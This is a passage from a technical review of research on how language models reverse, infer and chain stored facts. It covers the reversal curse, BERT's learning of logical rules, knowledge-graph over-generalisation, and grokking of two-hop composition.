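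In both kinds of network, the state for the reverse fact was far from the state for the forward one. In the masked network, it was about as distant as the state for an unrelated fact. This is some evidence that the two directions are stored separately, but the network is about to produce B in one case and A in the other, and that alone should push the two states apart. A model that stored both directions in one shared record might show similar distances.

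Their next test allows for such a difference. A network might turn any fact into its reverse by a fixed shift in its internal space, much as the shift from "king" to "queen" resembles the shift from "man" to "woman" in older word representations. The researchers computed two kinds of difference vector, where h is the internal state for a fact:

Δ_rev = h(A > B) − h(B < A)

Δ_other = h(A > B) − h(some other fact)

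They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two kinds apart. If reversal had a characteristic shift, the classifier should detect it; otherwise it should score around 50%. For the left-to-right variant, it could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact. For the masked network, it mainly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same first entity.

As Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge, the classifier detects only linear structure. A fixed shift would not capture a relationship like Kim and colleagues' transposed matrices, for example, although those matrices came from different networks. The evidence against a shared record is therefore moderate, and much weaker than the evidence that masked training produces correct reversals.

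### Why masked diffusion models can reuse a fact in reverse

Masked diffusion models extend masked training to writing whole texts. They learn to fill in texts with a random share of the words hidden, from none to all. To write, they start with every word hidden and fill in the text over several rounds. The reversal curse affects them much less than next-token models, and the usual explanation is that they learn from context on both sides.

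*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* argues that this explanation is incomplete. Hiding "Ann" in "Ann husband Ben" trains a model to recover "Ann" from "Ben" when "Ben" comes after the missing name. In the question "Ben wife", "Ben" comes before the missing name, and training on one order does not obviously help with the other.

The paper's answer uses the table Y again. In a one-layer network, the support that Ben at position j gives to Ann at a hidden position i is the product

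β(i, j) × Y(Ann, Ben)

The attention weight β depends on the positions of the two words, but the entry Y(Ann, Ben) does not, provided that the network uses position only to direct attention. Next-token training on "Ann husband Ben" leaves this entry unchanged, but each training step that hides Ann in a sentence containing Ben raises it, by the same calculation as in the previous section. The reverse question can then use the raised entry even though Ben is on the other side of the gap, as long as the gap still attends to Ben.

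Whether seeing other facts in both directions teaches the inverse depends on how the network encodes position. The paper analyses two common methods that encode the distance between words. ALiBi adds a fixed amount to the attention score according to distance, so the scores in the two arrangements are perfectly correlated. RoPE, which most current language models use, rotates the vectors that attention compares. The paper proves that RoPE's scores are positively correlated on average, under assumptions about those vectors that it calls an idealisation. An older method adds a position vector to each word's vector, so the stored evidence also depends on position, which should weaken the transfer.

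A one-layer experiment tested these predictions with strings that contained one lowercase letter, its uppercase partner and zeros in the remaining places. In training, the lowercase letter always came first. The test put it second and asked the model to recover it from the uppercase one. These are the accuracies for strings of ten characters:

| Position method | Training order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
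| Added to the word vector | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |

The one-layer next-token model of the previous section, by contrast, got no reverse answers right. The ranking of the three methods is good evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers changed only the position encoding. They saw the same signs when they fine-tuned LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, on parent-child facts stated in one direction. The probability of the correct reverse answer rose steadily but stayed below that of the forward answer.

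However, the letter strings contain no relation. The theory explains how a network can get from Ben back to Ann but, as the paper acknowledges, not how a model learns that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". The paper also warns that the same reuse could make a model reverse facts that should not be reversed.

Zhu and colleagues also found no substantial gap when they trained a diffusion model on their families. It answered questions about equally well in both orders, scoring about four percentage points higher in the reverse order. They had to rearrange the training text first, because the model could otherwise restore a partly hidden sentence by copying from its inverse in the same paragraph. Their fine-tuning method for diffusion models was still immature, so they draw only a qualitative conclusion.

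### Training on reversed text

A next-token model can get similar practice from reversed text. Golovneva and colleagues added a reversed copy of every training text and kept ordinary next-token prediction. A reversed copy of "Ann's husband is Ben" would read roughly "Ben is husband Ann's", so the model learns to predict "Ann" after reading "Ben". The copy does not state the inverse fact in normal language, so the model has to apply what it learns from the scrambled text to ordinary questions.

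On the 5,000 withheld symbol pairs, reversing every word gave 95.8% accuracy with two-word names but only 2.0% with five-word names. Reversing the sentence while keeping each name intact gave 100% at every length. Full reversal probably did worse because it teaches a model to write names backwards, and the model then has to convert "Wall Scott Emily" into the usual order. The identity bridge also had problems with long names.

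The method also worked on the invented biographies of Allen-Zhu and Li. Given all six details about a person, a model trained with intact names produced the full name 99.0% of the time, compared with 0.0% after ordinary training. Reversing every word produced the right surname 99.3% of the time but never the full name. When the question supplied only a birth date, every method scored zero.

Golovneva and colleagues used reversed text to pretrain a model with 1.4 billion weights on a trillion tokens of real text, and the gains were modest. Given the name of a celebrity's parent and asked to name the celebrity, the model was right at least once in ten attempts on 10.4% of questions, compared with 3.9% for a model trained on twice as much text in the ordinary order. The reversed-text version that scored highest on standard benchmarks was trained on text with random segments reversed. It averaged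 48.8%, slightly below the ordinary model's 49.4%.

### Word order and the meaning of the relation

These remedies work because they train a model to produce Ann when given Ben, which the ordinary text never does. Several further results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that most of the failure comes from the lack of this training rather than from not having learned the inverse relation.

Their models also did worse when a question reversed the order of a fact stated in the text. After reading "A is the father of B", a model does not need to work out an inverse relation to answer "Who is the father of B?", but accuracy on such questions peaked at about 50%. Reversed questions about friends were also about as hard as those about fathers and sons, even though "friend" is its own inverse and the model does not need to find a new word.

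For job facts, the gap between the two kinds of question almost disappeared. The text gave each job in both orders, with wordings such as "chef is the job of A" and "A works as a chef". Seeing the tested fact itself in both orders helped, whereas seeing thousands of other families both ways had not closed the gap for the people under test.

Zhu and colleagues go further and say they have verified that the curse does not come from a failure to understand inverse relations. Their evidence does not quite establish this, because the same-order test allows the shortcut described above, the database has only three pairs of inverse relations, and most of the results come from a single training run. However, Lampinen and colleagues' network reversed facts in its prompt but failed to reverse the same kind of fact stored in its weights, which is hard to explain if the obstacle were understanding the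 relation.

A network trained from scratch can learn what the relation words mean only from instances of the rule, but a pretrained model's earlier training text usually contained those words, which may be why GLM needed no reversed facts in its fine-tuning text.

The identity bridge from the previous section shows that the practice can be indirect. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* proves that, in its one-layer setting, the method is equivalent to learning from other complete cases. The phrase "Alice's husband" acts as a subject with two properties, a name (Bob) and a wife (Alice). The text gives only the name for "Bob", and the model carries the wife over from "Alice's husband". The training text makes the model produce "Alice" after "Alice's husband" but never after "Bob".

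## Which logical rules are learned, and where they are over-applied

Inversion is one of the rules an experimenter can build into a database. In 2020, Kassner and colleagues compared six of them using BERT, an early masked language model from Google. BERT is tiny by current standards, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but the flaws they found behind those scores still matter to anyone testing a model for rules.

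For each rule, Kassner and colleagues generated a separate training text from 5,000 invented entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes (properties such as "fast"). Half of the relations followed the rule and the other half occurred only in random facts. They trained BERT from scratch on each text, then had it predict the last word of implied facts that the text left out. The examples below use ordinary words in place of the invented ones.

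| Rule | Form | Example | Precision on withheld facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | (x, r, y) ⇔ (x, s, y) | Birds can fly ⇔ birds are able to fly | 98.28% |
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇔ (y, r, x) | Ann is married to Ben ⇔ Ben is married to Ann | 98.40% |
| Inversion | (x, r, y) ⇔ (y, s, x) | Ann's husband is Ben ⇔ Ben's wife is Ann | 87.21% |
| Implication | (x, r, a) ⇒ (x, s, b), (x, s, c) and so on | Kevin has flu ⇒ Kevin has a cough, a fever and so on | 80.53% |
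| Negation | (x, r, a) ⇔ (x, not r, b), where a and b are opposites | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 20.54% |
| Composition | (x, r, y) and (y, s, z) ⇒ (x, t, z) | Carl's mother is Ann and Ann's husband is Ben ⇒ Carl's father is Ben | 0.01% |

BERT recalled at least 99.95% of the facts in its training text for every rule, so forgetting does not explain the low scores. Its high score on inversion, where GPT-style models have failed, is less surprising given that its masked training also hides the first entity of a fact.

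### Reversing relations that have no reverse

BERT's 98% symmetry score greatly overstates how well it learned the rule, because it also reversed nearly every relation that was not symmetric. The researchers found this by testing BERT on reversed facts from the random relations.

Kassner and colleagues point out that BERT's training text had contained no evidence that some relations cannot be reversed, so they added relations that were clearly not symmetric. For such a relation r, the text might include the facts that x has relation r to y and that y has relation r to z, but never that y has relation r to x. BERT memorised these facts, but in the test it recognised only 14.85% of such cases as non-symmetric and still reversed the rest.

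Inversion had the same problem. If a model like this reads that Ann's husband is Ben, it may correctly conclude that Ben's wife is Ann, but also that Ann's wife is Ben and that Ben's husband is Ann. When the researchers added counter-evidence for each pair of facts, precision on inversion fell from 87% to 17%. The drop may overstate the problem, because the added facts gave the subject of each test question a second partner, so BERT had a memorised answer competing with the one it was supposed to infer.

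Kassner and colleagues think that people, unlike the models, will probably not assume that a new verb can be reversed, because almost all English verbs describe relations that are not symmetric. They also warn that a model with millions of examples of each relation might not over-generalise symmetry in this way. Models can avoid this error, since the masked networks of Coda-Forno and colleagues never reversed a fact when prompted with the wrong relation.

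Models trained on real text are harder to judge. Kassner and colleagues tested large versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model, on five real relations, and found them very consistent about borders and capitals. But Google returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta", so both statements may have been in the training data. The models did worse on opposites. They often gave the same word as both the opposite and the synonym of another word, producing statements such as "high is the same as low". They seem to have learned that the two words are associated.

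### Testing where a rule should not apply

A test can distinguish a model that has learned which relations are symmetric from one that reverses every relation only if it includes cases where the symmetry rule appears to apply but does not.

Liu, Cuenca Grau and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion*, built tests for over-applied rules in programs that fill gaps in a database directly and read no text. One of their examples is the rule that x is y's mother if x is a parent of y and x gave birth to y. A program might instead learn that every parent is a mother, in which case it would identify every real mother correctly but also call every father a mother. Tests usually create wrong facts by swapping in a random entity, which might produce "Ann's mother is Chicago", and a program with the simpler rule easily rejects that. Liu and colleagues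 instead generated wrong facts by dropping conditions from the rule, so their test includes fathers labelled as mothers.

Eight programs were tested on how reliably they scored true facts above false ones, where 50% is chance. For rules with two conditions on the same pair of entities, the average was 96% against random false facts and 85.6% against targeted ones. The targeted false facts were also in the training data, so the programs had a chance to learn from them.

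Two of the eight programs write out the rules they find, so readers can see directly where a rule is over-simplified. For one type of rule with three premises, Liu and colleagues listed the versions with premises missing. The rules found by one program, AnyBURL, implied 99.5% of these faulty versions.

Some programs over-apply rules because of how they represent relations. TransE, a well-known example, gives each entity and each relation a vector and tries to make subject + relation equal to object. Suppose it fits these three facts exactly:

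Carl + mother = Ann

Ann + husband = Ben

Carl + father = Ben

Adding the first two equations and comparing the result with the third gives

mother + husband = father

This equation has no term for any particular person, so it applies to every child in the database, including those whose mothers have remarried. *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that one complete example is enough to cause this in several popular programs. It proposes representing each relation by a full matrix instead. One example then restricts the matrices only for the entity involved, and a rule becomes universal only after training has included examples of it for about as many independent entities as the vectors have dimensions.

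Their method reduces over-application only modestly. They took patterns that hold in only a few cases and divided the average distance score of the true conclusions by that of the other conclusions the pattern would predict. A ratio of 1 means that the method does not separate the two groups, and a lower ratio is better. Four older methods scored between 0.910 and 0.927, and the new one scored 0.869.

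Language models do not have to satisfy equations like these, but they can also generalize a pattern from very few examples. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, fine-tuned five pretrained models on text about invented people. The text gave everyone's city but the language of only a fifth of them. The models correctly inferred that another resident of Paris speaks French. They also made this kind of inference when the two facts were unrelated. If the Paris residents in the training examples wrote code in Java, the models tended to conclude that another Paris resident did too. Four examples of each pairing were enough for the models to make these inferences.

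Huang and colleagues ranked the expected answer among ten candidates, where 0 is the best rank and about 4.5 is chance. Real pairs of cities and languages had average ranks between 0.00 and 0.13. Arbitrary pairs mostly averaged between 0.15 and 2.1, but Qwen-2-7B was at chance for cities paired with the wrong languages. Real pairs were probably easier because they agreed with what the models already knew.

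Huang and colleagues call the Java inference a hallucination, but in the training text every Paris resident whose programming language was given used Java. A careful reader who knew nothing about cities or programming might draw the same conclusion. That reader would need background knowledge or a counterexample to tell that one regularity is a law and the other a coincidence. Huang and colleagues trace both kinds of inference to the preference for a small nuclear norm that also makes the identity bridge work.

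### What made negation and composition learnable

Kassner and colleagues reduced the number of attributes from 1,000 to 125, which left far fewer pairs of opposites for BERT to learn, and its precision on negation rose from about 21% to 91%. BERT could then learn that "big" goes with "not small" much as it learned that flu goes with a cough.

BERT still did not understand the word "not". The researchers added random facts about attributes that had no opposites, some with "not" and some without, and then tested the same facts with the "not" inserted or removed. In 38% of cases, BERT tended to predict both versions, for example that something is blue and that it is not blue. The 91% result therefore reflects knowledge of which words are opposites.

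Composition needs two stored facts, and BERT failed at it with every number of layers from one to twelve. Longer training did not help. The researchers then sorted the entities into groups of ten, stated which entities belonged together, and made each relation hold between whole groups, so that every plane is faster than every car and every car is faster than every bike. Precision on the withheld conclusions, such as that a particular plane is faster than a particular bike, peaked at 76%.

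Kassner and colleagues conclude that models can learn two-step rules when the entities have a rich structure. But a model could pass their test without chaining facts, because the training text still contained about 90% of the conclusions. If the missing conclusion was that a particular plane is faster than a particular bike, the text still stated that nearly every other plane is faster than that bike, and that the plane is faster than nearly every other bike. A model that had learned to group planes and bikes could fill in the missing pair without using any facts about cars. Later studies give better evidence of chaining, because their transformers combined two stored facts without such groups.

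Kassner and colleagues also tested how well a model learns exceptions to a rule. They trained a one-layer BERT on a text with more facts than it could store, in which groups of entities mostly shared the same attributes. It recalled all the facts that fitted the group pattern, even though each appeared only once, and about 80% of the exceptions. When every exception appeared ten times, BERT learned all of them, but its recall of the facts that fitted the pattern dropped to about 90%. Learning rules saves a model memory, and a model with too little memory may remember more exceptions at the expense of regular facts, or the reverse, depending on how often it reads each.

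### Missing edges in a graph grown from rules

Kassner and colleagues used one rule per text in their experiments, which is far simpler than real knowledge. *Do Larger Language Models Imply Better Reasoning?* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) combined many rules in one graph. A revised version, *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, is an ICML 2026 paper. This team is different from Wang, Yue and colleagues, who ran the grokking experiments.

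The program invents random rules, each of which derives one relation from a chain of two to four others, just as "father" follows from "mother" and "husband". It starts the graph with complete examples of every rule, then adds entities one at a time, linking each mostly to entities that already have many links. As in real databases, a few entities end up with many links and many end up with few. The program periodically searches the graph for facts that follow from the rules and adds them.

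A typical graph had 10,000 entities, 100 relations and 50 rules. The training text consisted of 100,000 triples, half of which followed from others by a rule. Random identifiers replaced all names, so the wording offered no clues. The researchers trained transformers of many sizes on these triples alone, with no questions or written-out chains.

The test used 1,000 missing edges, which are triples that are absent from the training text but follow from it by one of the rules. For each, the model received the subject and the relation and chose between the correct object and nine wrong ones. Its answer was the option it gave the highest probability, so guessing would score 10%. This format does not penalise a model for misspelling a random identifier or for producing another object that is also correct. The researchers also measured the test loss, which depends only on the probability the model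 gives to the correct object.

Wang, Tan and colleagues first saw the main effect on FB15K-237, a database of 310,116 real facts. As the models grew, the training loss kept falling, but the test loss fell and then rose in a U-shaped curve. Accuracy dropped only slightly. They attribute the rise in test loss to memorisation, since a large network can store the training triples without finding the regularities behind them.

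On the synthetic graphs, the model size with the lowest loss shrank with longer training until it settled after about 4,000 steps. The best accuracy stayed about the same regardless of training length, which suggests that the graph limits it. The revised paper puts less weight on the harm from larger size and more on the finding that a small model, given enough training, can match the best loss of a larger one. It treats the optimal size as the smallest that is sufficient.

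The ceiling and the U-shape may not hold under other training settings. The researchers used no weight decay and stopped after 10,000 steps, or roughly a hundred passes through the 100,000 triples. Some of the grokking experiments described earlier needed weight decay and far longer training.

### Graph search entropy

To predict the optimal size, Wang, Tan and colleagues define a measure of a graph's complexity called graph search entropy. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and choosing between eight equally likely options takes three bits. Imagine someone walking through the graph from entity to entity, choosing links so that the route is as unpredictable as possible. The measure adds the uncertainty about the next entity to the uncertainty about the next relation, and multiplies the sum by the number of entities:

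H(G) = N_e × (log λ + H^r(G))

N_e is the number of entities, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table showing which entities are linked. The logarithm of λ is the uncertainty per step about the next entity, and H^r(G) is the uncertainty per step about the relation.

For example, if 10,000 entities each link to eight different entities through eight different relations, λ is 8. Each step then carries three bits of uncertainty about the entity and three about the relation, which comes to 60,000 bits across all 10,000 entities.

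Across the synthetic graphs, the optimal size rose almost linearly with this quantity (R² = 0.85). The linear fit also closely predicted the optimal size for FB15K-237. Each additional bit of entropy required about 124 more parameters, which works out to about 0.008 bits per parameter.

Wang, Tan and colleagues contrast this with Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate that models can store two bits of knowledge per parameter. They suggest that reasoning over facts is much harder than memorising them, but note that the two figures measure different things. The storage estimate measures the information needed to generate the facts, while graph search entropy measures how unpredictable a walk through them is, so the figures do not show that reasoning needs 250 times as many parameters as memorising.

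### A learned rule or graph statistics

If a model predicts missing edges correctly, that is some evidence that it learned the rules, since every test fact follows from them. But a model could produce several of the results by learning only which entities tend to occur with which relations.

The optimal network size barely changed when the researchers varied the number of rules from 5 to 50, so it evidently depends on the size and complexity of the graph. The proof behind the scaling law is consistent with this. To show that a network of the predicted size is sufficient, Wang, Tan and colleagues construct one that contains no rules. It stores a separate set of numbers for each entity, describing the entity's likely objects, and looks them up.

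Accuracy improved as the share of derivable triples in the training text rose, up to a threshold, and was highest with about 20 rules. It also improved when the graph contained extra relations that no rule used. The researchers think that in a graph with few relations, a model can mistake an accidental correlation for a rule, and that extra relations make the two easier to tell apart. This is plausible, but they infer it from accuracy alone.

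Ten options may also make the test too easy. *What is Learned in Knowledge Graph Embeddings?* (Douglas, Simkin and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in a benchmark taken from Wikidata, where TransE ranks each correct answer among 500 randomly chosen wrong ones. One relation links people to the languages they speak. Only about 250 of the 2.5 million entities are languages, so a random list of 500 has about a 5% chance of containing even one, and the right answer is usually the only language on the list. A baseline that ignored the subject and favoured objects that often occur with the relation reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23 when predicting objects.

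TransE scored 0.43 on the same benchmark, and popular accounts credited such scores to learned rules. But when Douglas and colleagues replaced every relation in the database with a single one, which should destroy any rule that depends on telling relations apart, TransE still scored 0.36. With more plausible wrong answers in the list, its score dropped to 0.13, and to 0.06 without the relation labels. *Are We Wasting Time?* (2024) later confirmed the general problem, showing that smaller random samples of wrong answers inflate the expected score more. In small synthetic graphs, however, Douglas and colleagues found that programs like TransE could learn rules, though irrelevant links made this harder.

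Wang, Tan and colleagues' graphs restrict which relations each entity can have, so a model could probably rule out many random options by type. It could also favour hubs, the entities that are the objects of many facts. The test loss is less affected because it does not depend on the options, but it also improves when a model merely narrows its guesses to the right type. A stricter test would include wrong options that the rule almost reaches. For the question of who Carl's father is, these would include Ann, whom the rule's first step finds, and the husbands of other women.

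*Understanding Reasoning Ability of Language Models From the Perspective of Reasoning Paths Aggregation* (2024) suggests that there may be no sharp line between rules and statistics. The researchers trained a small transformer on random walks through knowledge graphs and found that its predictions were very close to those of a simple formula. The formula scores each candidate by adding up the probabilities of the paths that lead to it, with more weight on some sequences of relations than on others. In such a model, the path "mother, husband" could have a large weight for "father" and work almost like a rule, while "brother, friend" would have little weight. However, this transformer read whole paths during training, while the models of Wang, Tan and colleagues read only single triples, so those models may not combine evidence in the same way.

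## How a model learns to chain two stored facts

BERT's one good result on composition could have come from analogies between similar entities. Wang and colleagues ruled out such analogies in their grokking experiments by drawing every fact at random, and their transformer still learned to chain facts.

### Two thousand entities with random links

The database contains 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 facts, each linking it to another random entity through a different randomly chosen relation. That gives 40,000 atomic facts, which the researchers divided at random into 38,000 in-distribution (ID) and 2,000 out-of-distribution (OOD) facts.

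The training text contains all the atomic facts and a random selection of chains made from two ID facts. Each chain has the form "Carl, mother, husband, Ben", which leaves out the bridge entity, Ann. Each entity and each relation is a single token.

Each bridge entity is the subject of about 19 ID facts, so the database holds about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 chains of this kind. The main experiment put about 273,600 of them (38%) in the training text and tested the model on others. Random guessing among 2,000 entities would be right 0.05% of the time.

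The network, a standard eight-layer transformer with a weight decay of 0.1, fitted its training examples in about 14,000 steps, or roughly 23 passes through the text. Up to that point, its accuracy on unseen ID chains had not exceeded 9.2%. That accuracy approached 100% only after about 700,000 steps, or more than a thousand passes.

Accuracy on chains of two OOD facts stayed at zero even when the researchers extended training to two million steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the dataset in *Loop, Think, & Generalize* and also got zero accuracy from an ordinary eight-layer network. Later work, including *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), traced the failure to the second step of the chain, and Venuto and Venuto fixed it by changing how the text presents atomic facts.

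Success on ID chains did not depend on the details of the network, and larger networks differed only in needing fewer steps. Wang and colleagues also tried two-token names, like a first name and a surname, with many entities sharing each part. This delayed chaining but did not prevent it. Two-token names had a larger effect in Wang and Sun's experiments, where they reduced accuracy on reversed facts to zero.

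### The ratio of chained examples to atomic facts

How long the model takes to generalise depends mainly on the ratio

φ = (chained training examples) / (ID atomic facts)

In the main experiment, φ is 273,600 / 38,000 = 7.2. This is also the average number of training chains that use an ID fact as their second step, so φ measures how often the text reuses a fact.

Wang and colleagues kept the same 2,000 entities and varied the ratio of chained examples to single facts. The higher the ratio, the sooner the model answered unseen chains. At a ratio of 18.0, it reached 96.7% accuracy on them before it had finished fitting the training text, so the long delay disappeared. At that ratio, however, the training text contained about 95% of all possible ID chains.

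Adding chained examples also makes the training text longer, and some earlier explanations of grokking held that a model begins to generalise once its training set passes a critical size. To test the effect of size alone, the researchers varied the number of entities while keeping the ratio of chained examples to atomic facts at 9.0. The number of passes through the text between fitting the training examples and answering unseen chains hardly changed. They conclude that the composition of the training text matters and its size does not.

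Venuto and Venuto report that a graph of 2,000 entities took many more steps to learn than one of 200. This is compatible with the result, because each pass through a longer text takes more steps. Their smaller graph was also denser, with only 20 relations and every entity having all of them.

Each entity always has 20 facts, so a higher ratio also means that the text covers a larger share of the possible chains. The experiments do not separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of this coverage.

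*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) raised the ratio of chained to atomic facts to teach models to answer real questions. The researchers expanded a set of 200 atomic and 100 chained facts about real people to 800 and 5,000, which raised the ratio from 0.5 to 6.25. They found this was enough to trigger grokking.

### What each solution has to store

Wang and colleagues explain why the ratio matters by counting what the network must store. In the main experiment, memorising the 40,000 atomic facts and all 273,600 chained answers requires storing 313,600 answers.

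A network that chains facts needs all 40,000 atomic facts in its lower layers for the first step, and a second copy in its upper layers of every fact that serves as a second step. Only ID facts serve as second steps, so the upper layers need at most 38,000 copies, which brings the total to at most 78,000. The table gives the counts for four ratios the researchers tried.

| Ratio φ | Chained examples | Stored answers if memorising | Stored answers if chaining | Memorising ÷ chaining |
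|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 245,200 | 78,000 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 313,600 | 78,000 | 4.0 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 382,000 | 78,000 | 4.9 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 724,000 | 78,000 | 9.3 |

If N is the number of ID facts, and the few OOD facts are left out, memorising takes N(1 + φ) entries and chaining takes at most 2N. If chaining takes the full 2N, memorising needs (1 + φ)/2 times as many entries. That factor doesn't depend on N, which is why a larger database with the same φ doesn't make the model generalise sooner. When φ is 1 or less, chaining needs no fewer entries than memorising. This may partly explain why BERT failed at composition, since φ was only one half if each conclusion in its training text came with its own two premises.

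The network has enough capacity to memorise all 313,600 answers, and at first it does. Running out of capacity is therefore not why it later switches to chaining facts. Naming one of 2,000 entities takes about 11 bits, so the answers amount to roughly 3.4 million bits. At Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of two bits per parameter, storing them takes under two million parameters, and this network has more than 50 million.

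Weight decay then works against the memorised answers by shrinking the weights that store them. At each step, the training procedure multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay, and then adds a correction that reduces the prediction error. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, each step shrinks a weight by one part in 100,000. A weight that receives no corrections falls to about 37% of its size in 100,000 steps.

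While the network relies on memorised answers, each one needs its own corrections to maintain it. But at a ratio of 7.2, the weights that store a fact in the upper layers serve seven chained examples on average. As the chaining route starts giving correct answers, the errors that maintained the memorised answers shrink, and weight decay gradually erases those answers. The slow decay fits the long delay, although Wang and colleagues do not derive the delay from it.

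They confirmed one prediction of this account, that stronger weight decay would make the model generalise sooner and weaker decay would make it generalise later. But weight decay is probably not the only cause. Kohli and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01, ten times lower, and their ordinary network still progressed from memorising to chaining ID facts. Wang and colleagues also credit gradient descent's own tendency to favour simpler solutions.

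The number of stored answers is only a rough estimate of the size of the weights. It can indicate which solution needs smaller weights once the network has learned it, but not how hard that solution is to find.

### From Carl to Ben, layer by layer

To check that the network chains facts, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens and activation patching to 300 training examples at a ratio of 9.0. For the patching, they replaced one input word with another of the same kind, such as "mother" with "employer", so that the answer changed. They then copied one hidden state from the altered run into the original run and counted how often the model's top answer changed.

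After grokking, the states that matter for "Carl, mother, husband" are these:

| Position | Input | After layer 5 | After layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Carl" | Carl | no longer needed | |
| "mother" | mother | Ann | |
| "husband" | husband | still "husband" | Ben |

In the first five layers, attention at the position of "mother" brings in "Carl" from the position before it, and the network retrieves the first fact, (Carl, mother, Ann). The state at "mother" now favours Ann.

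The state above "husband" mostly just stores the relation. Patching showed that changing "Carl" or "mother" in the input no longer affects this state at layer 5, so the network has not yet started the second step there.

In the last three layers, the position of "husband" receives Ann from the position of "mother". The "husband" position now holds both parts of the second question, who Ann's husband is, and the network recalls (Ann, husband, Ben). The state after layer 8 favours Ben, and the network outputs Ben.

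The network needs two copies of its facts because it recalls the first fact in the lower layers and the second in the upper layers, and an ordinary transformer's layers do not share weights. A fact such as (Ann, husband, Ben) must therefore be stored in both the lower and upper layers to serve as either the first or the second fact in a chain.

Patching showed that the network began to rely on the bridge entity only during grokking. Before that, it probably mapped the three input words directly to a memorised answer. During grokking, the state above "husband" also came to encode the relation more clearly. Both changes suggest that grokking consists mainly of building the second lookup in the upper layers.

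### The bridge entity is readable before the model uses it

The logit lens showed Ann in the state above "mother" throughout this process, even early on, when the state hardly affected the answer. In a next-token model, the state above a word depends only on that word and the words before it, so the state above "mother" is identical in "Carl, mother" and in "Carl, mother, husband". The training text states that Carl's mother is Ann, so training pushes that state towards Ann whether or not the network learns to chain facts. Finding the bridge entity there is therefore no evidence of chaining.

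Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, used a dataset of the same design to test whether a network can use a bridge entity whenever the entity can be read from its hidden states. At layer 5 of their eight-layer network, the logit lens identified the bridge entity of in-distribution (ID) facts in 92.1% of cases while the network was still memorising, and in 98.8% once it could answer unseen chains. That increase of about seven percentage points is too small to explain the new ability.

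They also used a stricter form of patching, which tests what a state represents as well as whether it matters. In the family example, they would take the state above "mother" from "Carl, mother, husband" and put it in the same position in an unrelated question, such as "Eve, brother, employer". If the state works as a general representation of Ann, the model should now name Ann's employer, and any other answer counts as a failure. The test almost never succeeded during memorisation, but it often did after the network had learned to chain, mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation.

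In between, the network came to represent each bridge entity more consistently. Several questions can lead through Ann, for example "Carl, mother" and "Ben, wife". At first, these questions produced hidden states that pointed in different directions, even though the logit lens could find Ann in most of them. As accuracy on unseen chains rose, the states for the same entity became more similar. This similarity is plausibly necessary for chaining, because the upper layers can apply one stored fact about Ann to every question only if her representation is much the same each time.

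However, a consistent representation is not enough. With larger networks, and with chains of three facts, the states clustered early, but accuracy on unseen chains then rose only gradually. The network still had to learn the second lookup, as Wang and colleagues' analysis also suggests.

### Learning a premise from its conclusions

Ye and colleagues also trained a network on chained examples alone, without any atomic facts. It still learned to answer unseen ID chains, though it took longer. This is possible because chained examples contain indirect evidence about the bridge entity. If "Carl, mother, husband" and "Dora, mother, husband" both have the answer Ben, and the two children's answers also match for their mother's brother and employer, a network can treat "Carl, mother" and "Dora, mother" as the same unnamed person.

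In another test, they kept most of the atomic facts but left out some that the chains depended on. The text might contain "Carl, mother, husband, Ben" without ever stating that Carl's mother is Ann. When asked for the missing facts, the model supplied them. Other atomic facts about Ann had connected the model's internal representation of her to her name, and the chains had given "Carl, mother" the same representation. The model had inferred an unstated premise from stated conclusions, the reverse of the usual test.

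Accuracy on unseen chains can rise late in training even when the network does not use a bridge entity. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied transformers whose layers share weights. In one training run, accuracy on unseen chains rose long after the network had fitted its training text, as in ordinary grokking, but the logit lens did not find the bridge entity in the middle layers. The lens can miss information, but this network also could not combine newly learned atomic facts with old ones. Networks that did recover the bridge entity could combine them immediately, provided that the new fact came first in the chain.

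They also dispute that the delay is necessary. When they added chained examples for the facts that had lacked them, their network needed 300,000 training steps instead of about a million, and it followed the same route to the answer. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that a high enough ratio removes the delay.

### Chains of three and four facts

Longer chains require far more examples. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer GPT-2-style networks on chains of two, three and four facts. The training text describes invented people in sentences such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", followed by questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The model has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They used two databases, one with 250 people and 10 relations and the other with 500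 people and 20 relations.

For each chain length, the researchers increased the number of training questions in steps until accuracy on unseen questions passed 80%. All the questions start from one fifth of the people, which fixes the number of possible questions.

| Database | Facts in chain | Possible questions | Training questions needed | Share of possible questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80% |
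| Smaller | 3 | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% |
| Smaller | 4 | 500,000 | 80,000 | 16% |
| Larger | 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Larger | 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
| Larger | 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% |

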